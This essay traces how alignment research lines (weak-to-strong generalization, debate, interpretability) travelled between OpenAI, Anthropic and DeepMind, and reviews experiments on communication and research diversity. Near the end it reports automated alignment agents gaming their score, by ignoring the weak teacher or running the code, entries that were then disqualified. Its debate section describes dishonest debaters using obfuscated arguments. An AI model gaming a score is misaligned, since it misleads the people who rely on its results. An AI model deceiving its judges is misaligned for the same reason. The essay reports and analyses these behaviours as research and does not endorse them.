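
In July 2023, OpenAI launched its Superalignment team under Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the work. To train such a system on tasks that people can't judge unaided, the team wanted to use AI to help them evaluate the results, and to study how models generalise from tasks that people can judge.

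Burns and colleagues published the team's main paper on the second idea that December. They trained a small model (the teacher) on correct answers, had it label new examples and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. They hoped the student could already do the task from its earlier training, so that the labels only had to show it which task to do. They measured the result as performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct answers would score 90%, a PGR of 0.1 means the student scores 63%, and a PGR of 0.8 means it scores 84%.

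The results varied a lot between tasks:

- Language tasks: GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2.
- Chess puzzles: the PGR was close to 0 with the weakest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size. Passing the labels through a chain of models of increasing size also helped.
- Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer: the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

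The last result is the most worrying, because companies train chatbots on this kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for models smarter than people.

They also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when its teacher disagreed. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. However, the experiment may have been too easy. The student had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, whereas a model smarter than people would have no such examples. Future models may also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

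Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI merged the team into its wider research, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported. By the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", according to a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another author of the 2023 paper, had left OpenAI by August and later joined Anthropic too.

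In 2026, both co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's study of AI agents doing alignment research, with Wen, Qiu and others. The agents worked on the problem from the 2023 paper and were scored by PGR. Kirchner also co-wrote the follow-up about ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with Chen and Wen.

Confidentiality explains little of this. Anthropic could learn about the method without Leike, because OpenAI had released the paper and its code five months before he left. He brought a conviction that the problem deserved a team. Other groups took up the method from the publication alone. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, follows the same three training steps.

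It is less clear what happened to the topic at OpenAI. At least five of the paper's twelve authors had left by August 2024: Leike, Sutskever, and three whom Fortune (2024) listed among that summer's departures. Two who stayed later published on other subjects, Bowen Baker on chain-of-thought monitoring and Leo Gao on interpretability. In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment but does not mention weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI may still be working on weak-to-strong generalization privately.

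OpenAI kept the Superalignment team's larger goal. Pachocki still wants an automated researcher that can work on alignment, and so does Leike at Anthropic. Under the predictions set out earlier, this looks more like the spread of information than a leader's bet, because OpenAI continued to pursue the goal after Leike left and the two labs became more alike. However, Pachocki expects AI research to become automated anyway, so OpenAI might have adopted this goal without Leike.

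### Debate and Geoffrey Irving

Debate also began at OpenAI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear every argument for and against each place, but if both debaters choose their strongest points, a single line of argument can be enough for the judge to decide.

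The same trick can settle questions far too large for the judge. Suppose Alice lies about how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. Bob asks for her count in the lower half of the range, which also commits her to a count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts must be false, so Bob picks a half with a false count and asks again. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

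Debate assumes that an honest debater can always find the lie. Irving hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people at OpenAI, and he described the results in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Pairs of people argued about a physics problem in front of a judge who had not seen it. Barnes found and fixed several ways to cheat, but one remained. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side knew where the flaw was, then challenge the opponent to point it out. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

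Irving went on to lead DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, where work on the theory of debate continued. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But debaters must write out their whole argument in a form people can check, which for a large piece of software would mean explaining how and why every part works.

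Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought back shorter debates under new rules. The prover makes claims, the estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover must then say which probability is too high or too low.

Suppose exactly one of the 100 steps in Alice's argument is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob has to guess the false step, with a 1% chance of being right. Under the new rules, he gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice has no better estimate, so she can't reliably correct him, and she loses.

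An honest Alice can also lose with a true argument. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance (0.99^100). Alice may know that every step is certain, but she gains little by correcting one of Bob's estimates because each is off by only one percentage point. So the method guarantees an honest prover a win only if she can find an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences.

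Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 for what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Research on debate continued at DeepMind and, according to Shah and Farquhar, debate experiments now take up most of the amplified oversight team's effort. This is the clearest case of a research line continuing after its leader left, although Irving has kept working with DeepMind researchers. Two of them co-authored both the 2025 paper and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) with him.

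He also continued working on debate after he moved. In 2025 he co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. The idea has since spread further, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a project with Australia's AI safety institute.

### A disagreement that began inside one lab

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the debate paper, now runs Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving recalled that he and Amodei disagreed about generalisation when both worked at OpenAI, and sketched the question on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. As Irving tells it, Amodei thought that if you trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected an abrupt change once models became smarter than people, and thought evidence from weaker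 models could not show whether that change would be for the better.

They were colleagues at the same lab, so confidentiality between labs can't have caused this disagreement. This account is one man's memory of one argument, and Amodei might describe it differently. Still, it shows two future research leaders making different research bets before they worked at separate companies.

Irving's later experience at DeepMind increased his doubts. He worked on a model called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote very racist poems. A researcher at another lab who never saw such a failure might reasonably trust generalisation more, so a leader's convictions can depend partly on private evidence.

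Irving also suspects that people who trust generalisation are more likely to stay at the labs. A lab could then keep betting on generalisation for years without anyone ordering it to, because the people who doubted it had left.

This kind of sorting could make the labs resemble each other. Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026, argues that the labs' safety teams have mostly converged on a handful of approaches, nearly all experimental, with little theory behind them. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving blames groupthink, shared culture and a tendency to do whatever is easiest inside a company with access to the best models. Resolution's founders have an obvious interest in this argument because they are raising money for the research they say the labs neglect. But Irving has worked at two of the labs and advised a government body that studied all three. If he's right,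 the labs differ less from each other than from outside researchers who work on theory.

### Chris Olah and the lines that outlived their leaders

Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's focus on interpretability comes from its values and history. If so, Olah's years of earlier work on the subject are probably a large part of that history.

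OpenAI kept working on interpretability without him. Its Superalignment team planned to use AI to search for problems inside models, and the company later trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and built small models that are easier to interpret.

| Line of research | Who moved | The old lab afterwards | The new employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Olah, from OpenAI to Anthropic | Continued it | Published more of it than the other two labs in 2022–24 |
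| Debate | Irving, from OpenAI to DeepMind | Unclear | Developed the theory |
| Debate | Irving, from DeepMind to the UK institute | Continued it, with more experiments | Took it up |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Leike and Kirchner, from OpenAI to Anthropic | Unclear, but two authors who stayed changed subject | Took it up |
| Automated alignment research | Leike, from OpenAI to Anthropic | Made it a central aim | Took it up |

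In all five cases the new employer took up the work, but in none did the old lab clearly abandon it. Leaders seem to matter more for starting a line of research than for keeping it going. Once a lab has the staff and tools for a project, it can continue the work under someone else. If it does, the leader's move makes the two labs' research more similar.

These cases probably make leaders look more important than they are, because a leader who changes subject after moving leaves no line of research to trace. Anthropic may have hired Leike because it already wanted this work. According to Data Phoenix, a technology news site, Anthropic had people working on scalable oversight before he arrived, and they were to report to him, so he inherited part of his new team's work.

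When OpenAI's Superalignment team ended, co-founder John Schulman took over research on the risks of more powerful models, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. This could have been a better test of whether a new leader continues the research they inherit, but Schulman left within about three months, too soon to tell.

Research can also change direction while its leaders stay, if evidence changes their views. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at DeepMind gave up most of its work on sparse autoencoders after its own tests gave poor results. DeepMind's wider safety team moved towards working on Gemini's current problems because its members had changed their minds about how AI would develop.

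### Do guarded topics differ more?

If secrecy causes the differences between the labs' research, those differences should be largest on the subjects the labs guard most closely. Interpretability fits this prediction poorly. It is fairly easy to publish, yet Anthropic wrote about 70% of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' first count.

An obvious objection is that outsiders can't see how much the labs differ on secret subjects. Research on resisting attacks could vary far more across the labs than interpretability research does, and a count of published papers wouldn't show the difference.

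But researchers at the UK institute have seen parts of the confidential work while attacking the labs' safeguards to find weaknesses. Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, says the labs have chosen quite different technical approaches to safeguards, which is what the secrecy explanation predicts. But he says their approaches to character training are also quite different, even though much of the thinking behind them is public. According to Irving, Anthropic explains its values to Claude and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules and wants its models to defer more to people.

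The labs kept much of their work on tests for misalignment internal, but this doesn't seem to have made the tests very different. When Anthropic and OpenAI compared tests in 2025, OpenAI found that many of Anthropic's closely matched its own agenda.

| | Labs differ | Labs are similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly public** | Interpretability in 2022–24, character training | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
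| **Mostly private** | Safeguards against misuse | Tests for misalignment |

Every cell contains an example, so secrecy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the labs to differ. Five examples are far too few to rule out that secrecy increases the differences on average. Which cell an example belongs in also depends on where one draws the boundaries. For instance, the labs publish some of their safeguards research, and although they agree on monitoring, they have different plans for replacing it.

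A fairer test would give the same outsider access to several confidential and several open subjects at all three labs. The outsider would then rate how similar the labs' work was on each subject, without knowing what each lab had published. The UK institute could perhaps do this for safeguards, but it would need much wider access to cover training methods.

### Incentives and resources

Commercial incentives are the main alternative to both explanations. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that improve products soon, such as training on human feedback, over speculative ones such as debate. This could explain why the labs share so many methods, since they sell similar products to similar customers. Shah and Farquhar's team now works more closely with the people who build Gemini, and much of its recent research went into the product.

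Incentives explain the differences less well. DeepMind pursued debate even though it was too undeveloped to help any product in 2024. A reputation for interpretability mainly helps a company hire researchers, and it helps products only indirectly, if at all. OpenAI and DeepMind had the same reasons as Anthropic to want these benefits.

A company that sells to customers such as banks or hospitals may be an exception, because it could profit more from explaining its models' decisions, particularly if regulators require explanations. If one lab depended on such customers, its interest in interpretability might be commercial. Delaney and colleagues point out that this incentive is uncertain, because better interpretability could encourage governments to pass burdensome rules that companies want to avoid.

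Resources mattered a lot to the Superalignment team. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got that much. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

A lack of resources doesn't explain why some labs pursued weak-to-strong generalization and debate theory and others apparently didn't, although a shortage of computing power might have ended any research project, whoever led it. All the labs had the resources for both. Weak-to-strong generalization needs relatively few, because researchers can study it with any pair of models and don't need people to label the data, and debate theory needs even fewer.

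OpenAI also had the resources to keep its promise, but its executives chose to use the computers for other work. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that Leike wrote when he left that he had long disagreed with them about the company's core priorities. The research leaders and the executives had different priorities, and the executives controlled the budget. A study of research directors alone would miss this, and might attribute the end of the team to Leike's departure even though the lack of resources came first.

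### How secrecy can protect a leader's bet

Leadership and confidentiality can also both shape a research line. A leader chooses an approach for her own reasons, and confidentiality then hides it from people who might have talked her out of it.

Publication let outside researchers fix a mistake in the theory of debate. Irving and two DeepMind researchers wrote the first version of the prover-estimator paper, whose main theorem contained an error in the definition of a stable argument. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, from two American universities, found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. If DeepMind had kept the paper private, its researchers might have built on a faulty theorem for years.

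Outside readers make it more likely that an error in a proof will be found. Suppose each expert who studies a proof has a 10% chance of noticing a particular error. If people notice errors independently, five colleagues would have a 41% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9^5), and 50 outside readers would have a more than 99% chance. Colleagues who trained together and share a manager probably miss the same errors, so the true figure for the five is likely lower.

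Secrecy can also protect executives' decisions from outside pressure. OpenAI publicly promised the team computing power, but outsiders learned of the shortfall only from anonymous sources, after the team had broken up. If they had known earlier, they could have pressed the company to keep its promise or explain the change.

The same protection could help a good idea that outsiders dismissed too quickly. But Zollman's simulations suggest that it adds little when people are already stubborn, and a leader who has built a team that shares their views probably is.

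DeepMind's unpublished debate experiments now have this protection. Irving says that when today's models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Better models may overcome this weakness, or it may be a reason to spend the effort elsewhere. Outside researchers can check DeepMind's published theorems, but only its staff can compare Irving's description with the experimental results.

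## What happens to diversity when experimenters control what groups can see?

Experimenters can test the effect of communication directly by randomly assigning people to groups and controlling what each group sees. In several such experiments, people who saw more of each other's work tried fewer different solutions. Their final solutions were better on some tasks but not on others.

### A programming contest with three sets of rules

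Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a competitive programming platform. The 733 people who signed up had to write a program to annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. Boudreau and Lakhani divided them at random into three groups with similar skill ratings. In the closed group, competitors saw each other's scores but not each other's code. In the open group, anyone could read a submission as soon as it arrived. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

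Three experts then recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used. Every distinct combination of techniques counted as one approach.

| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Top final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group tried fewer approaches and produced the best program. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, viewing an average of 34 submissions each, and their scores tended to rise together. In the closed group, each person's scores rose and fell independently of everyone else's.

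The open group used 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but it also had 28% fewer active members. Because the number of approaches per person was almost the same, the lower total doesn't prove that people copied each other. The spread of submissions across approaches is better evidence. Boudreau and Lakhani squared each approach's share of the submissions and added up the squares, which gave 0.099 for the closed group and 0.149 for the open one. Dividing 1 by each figure gives the number of equally used approaches that would produce the same concentration, which is about ten for the closed group and about seven for the open one.

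The groups also had different incentives. In the open group, half the prize money went to people whose code the winners had used, so the top weekly prize for a program was $250 instead of $500. Its members reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the closed group. Weaker incentives may therefore explain some of the lost variety.

Boudreau and Lakhani wanted large groups, so they ran each set of rules only once. They warn against assuming that open rules generally produce better solutions. In *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction*, Wu, Li and Evans (2018) consider the contest's problem relatively simple and suggest that a complex one might give the opposite result, because an early lead would be a weaker sign of which approach would eventually win.

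The programmers could also use the scores to decide whose code to copy. An alignment lab that could read all its rivals' unpublished work would have no such scores, so it might copy less, or copy the wrong things. The group that began sharing code halfway through most resembles a lab that publishes its results late, as Google DeepMind reportedly does with some papers. That group kept almost as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score, although one contest isn't enough to show that a delay is best.

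### Isolated pairs that later met

Isolation worked much better in an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016), *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They had 144 students play a game in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had 72 turns to mix three ingredients. Certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient on one of two paths, A or B, and each new ingredient let players find the next one on the same path. After the third ingredient, players could get further only by combining discoveries from both paths.

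In 12 of the groups, all six players saw everyone's results after every turn. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time joined another pair for three turns and then returned to their original pair.

None of the fully connected groups found the third ingredient on both paths. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. If how the groups were connected made no difference, all seven successes would fall in the same condition only about once in 200 experiments.

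Players usually copied a discovery within two turns, so everyone in a fully connected group was soon on the same path. They stayed on it because going back to explore the other path would have meant making worse remedies for a while. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 turns.

In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs took the same path, which left them with nothing to combine. Three is the number expected by chance. If three isolated pairs each choose at random between two equally attractive paths, they all choose the same one a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), or in three groups out of 12. If each pair has an 80% chance of preferring path A, all three end up on the same path 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Three isolated labs could all choose the same approach in this way, particularly if their leaders had similar training.

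In the other two failed groups, the pairs started on different paths but abandoned one after meeting. Contact therefore led some groups to lose their variety and others to make good use of it.

Derex and Boyd designed their game to require combining discoveries. They also made learning effortless, whereas a small isolated group in the real world may lose skills when people leave. They think the best level of contact is probably somewhere between none and full. According to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, later modelling supports this, because groups with too few links never combine what they know.

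Some alignment research does require combining different methods. OpenAI's planned monitors, for example, would combine chain-of-thought monitoring with interpretability. But a player who visited another pair could see exactly how to make each of its ingredients, while a researcher who changes labs has to leave code and results behind. Isolation may therefore slow the labs down, as it did the pairs, without the full contact that later made the pairs' isolation worthwhile.

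### Groups that did better when news travelled faster

The best-known opposing evidence comes from *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012). In each of 256 online games, 16 people had 15 rounds to search a map for the point with the highest payoff. Each player could see the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Mason and Watts linked the players in eight ways, and the average distance between two players ranged from 2.2 links in the fastest network to almost 3.9 in the slowest.

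Groups in the faster networks earned more. Earlier simulations had suggested that slow networks would do better on a map like this one, with several peaks of different heights, because a group that communicates quickly can settle on a minor peak.

The statistical support is weaker than the number of games suggests. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of the games. A relationship this strong would arise by chance about 1% of the time when each game is counted separately, but 8% of the time when the games are averaged within each network, which leaves eight data points.

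Every player in every network also had exactly three neighbours. The experiment tested how quickly news spread through a group, and none of its networks isolated anyone. It provides little evidence about whether three labs should hide their results from each other, because any result one lab publishes reaches the other two in a single step.

### Why the experiments disagree

Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to whether progress builds on earlier discoveries. On the map, a player stuck on a minor peak can jump anywhere in one move, so settling there too early does little harm. In the remedy game, a group far along path A can't jump to the third ingredient on path B. It would have to start path B from the beginning, with poor remedies, which players don't want to do.

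The time allowed also matters. The fully connected groups in the remedy game led at first, and the pairs overtook them only after beginning to meet. If Derex and Boyd had stopped the game halfway, they would probably have concluded that full communication was better. Mason and Watts's players had only 15 rounds and wanted the highest total across them, which rewarded groups for finding something good early.

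Slower communication probably works better on difficult problems, as it does in Zollman's simulations. Brackbill and Centola (2020, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*) ran a data science competition in which the best solution found by anyone in a group was better in slow networks than in fast ones in every trial.

Even when the task stays the same, how people copy each other can reverse the result. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated ten networks and obtained both conflicting findings by changing only the copying rule. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, fast networks do better when people adopt the most common solution they see, while slower ones do better when people copy whoever is most successful. In a fast network,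 everyone can copy one person's early lead at once, but several people have to adopt a solution before it becomes the most common.

Whether people only copy each other or also work together matters too. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), people can collaborate, using their different perspectives to find solutions that none of them would have found alone. Dense networks were best for groups that mostly collaborated, and sparse ones for groups that mostly copied. Groups in a fully connected network could get both benefits if they collaborated first and copied later.

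Alignment research is difficult and partly cumulative, which should favour some isolation. But if powerful AI arrives soon, isolated lines of research might not mature and be combined in time. Labs that see their rivals' choices but not their results may copy the most common choice more than the most successful one. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, groups that copied this way did better when communication was fast.

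### Independent teams in published science

Experiments with students and programmers last hours or weeks. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) takes a longer view, examining 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. It compares the claims with a very large set of robotic experiments and counts a claim as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction.

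For 2,493 claims supported by several papers, they also measured how centralised the research was. In a centralised community, a few people co-write most of the papers on a claim. Centralised communities used more similar methods, and their claims replicated less often. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 70% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about a 46% chance.

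Papers with authors in common agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. When all the support for a claim came from a centralised community, even a widely supported claim was only about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

Danchev and colleagues didn't assign scientists to communities, so the cause could run the other way, with easily reproduced findings attracting more independent teams. Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two directions in a study of physics. They found that denser collaboration between universities narrowed the range of topics, and that this effect was stronger than the tendency of shared topics to bring universities together.

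For the AI labs, this supports independence more than secrecy. The separate teams in the drug studies published their results and could read each other's papers. Their agreement was valuable because different people had used different methods. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic reports that an alignment technique works, a second paper from Google DeepMind should add more confidence than a second one from Anthropic. DeepMind can write that paper only if Anthropic publishes the first.

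### Nine AI agents with a shared forum

The experiment closest to the labs' own work used AI agents instead of people. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reported on two teams, each with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, that researched weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. Each agent had its own workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could download each other's code. A server scored each attempt by performance gap recovered (PGR).

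Each agent in the directed team started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Agents in the undirected team received no suggestions.

Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The directed team reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The undirected agents, which Anthropic's announcement says "quickly settled on similar ideas", reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69.

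Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, including self-training (in which a model learns from its own labels), data filtering, ensembles of several models and an "other" category. They measured the diversity of ideas at each step as the Shannon entropy of the families that the active agents were working on.

If nine agents are working on nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If five are working on self-training, two on ensembles and two on data filtering, it is

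(5/9) × log₂(9/5) + 2 × (2/9) × log₂(9/2) ≈ 1.44 bits.

Entropy is 0 if all nine agents choose self-training. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents converged on a few families of ideas, while the directed team's ideas stayed varied.

Entropy may fall simply because some agents finish before others, since five agents can't have an entropy above log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Wen and colleagues limited this problem by leaving out the late steps with fewer than five agents, but a drop from nine agents to five would still lower the maximum by 0.85 bits.

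The experiment also had only one full-scale team of each kind. The published margins of error come from resampling individual agents, as if each had worked alone. But the agents read the same forum, so a single early post could have sent a whole team in one direction. Results from new teams might vary more than those margins suggest.

### Different starting points or better hints?

In this experiment, different starting points were enough to keep ideas varied, even though agents on both teams could communicate freely. A research director who assigns people to different approaches does something similar, and doesn't need to stop them talking. The experiment can't show what isolation does, because neither team was isolated. Testing that would require two more teams, one with suggestions and one without, whose agents couldn't see each other's work.

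It's less certain that variety caused the higher score. The suggestions came from people who knew the subject, and one good suggestion may have raised the score by itself. One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used a pattern inside the strong model that separates true from false answers, and a hint about interpretability might produce that kind of idea. Giving all nine agents that same hint would help show how much of the gain came from the advice and how much from variety.

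Judging by Wen and colleagues' smaller trials, the suggestions worked partly because they were vague. The agents did much worse when Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Most of those ideas clustered around a few approaches, such as self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice. Agents given only a general direction could drop such ideas after a quick test.

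The same trials compared three ways of sharing findings: a keyword search, a remote search tool, and copying every finding into each agent's own workspace. Agents did best with the copies, where they could come across results they wouldn't have known to search for. Easier access to each other's findings seems to have helped, although Wen and colleagues didn't report a trial with no sharing.

Isolation might have added little diversity among the undirected agents anyway, because they were copies of one model, and identical researchers may choose the same idea without any contact. In an extreme case of this, groups of 16 language-model agents played Mason and Watts's map game in an experiment by He and colleagues. Each group ran on a single OpenAI model, and the agents chose the exact centre of the map for 7,677 of their 7,680 first moves, before they had seen anyone else's results.

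He and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to choose their first point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the slowest and fastest networks differed by less than three points. Faster networks did measurably better only when the agents started in different places, presumably because agents who have all looked at the same spot have no new information to share.

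These agents also copied more than the human players did. Between 77% and 86% of the agents' later moves landed next to a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for people, and their copying depended less on how well the neighbour had done. The study used one model and a simple map, so other models may behave differently. Its findings are consistent with Anthropic's result that the starting point can matter a great deal.

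### From nine agents to thousands of employees

The staff of the three labs are much less alike than nine copies of Claude. They studied different subjects and have seen different projects fail, so they should need less help to start from different ideas. This variety could shrink if labs hand more of their research to copies of their own models. Each lab's agents might then converge on the ideas its model tends to produce, which would make research more uniform within a lab and possibly more different between labs.

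The agents also shared more with each other than companies do. Their logs recorded every failed attempt by default, while the labs rarely publish their own failures. The nine agents are therefore a better model of a team inside one lab than of three competitors.

The biggest obstacle to applying the result more widely is that the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and learn the PGR each time. Most alignment problems have no such score, and Anthropic says it chose this one because it suits automation unusually well. A score makes it safe to explore widely, since agents can quickly identify bad ideas and recognise good ones. Without it, nine agents pursuing different approaches might have no way to agree on which was best.

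The agents sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see which worked. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but in a field without agreed tests it would be harder to notice that a popular method had succeeded without solving the problem.

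The agents' methods also carried over unevenly to other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but here it improved the result by half a point, which was within the range of chance. They suspect that their way of drawing out what the larger model already knew was too crude, and they tested only this one method. So the varied team was clearly better at raising its score on two small models, but nobody has yet shown that it found a better way to align a large one.
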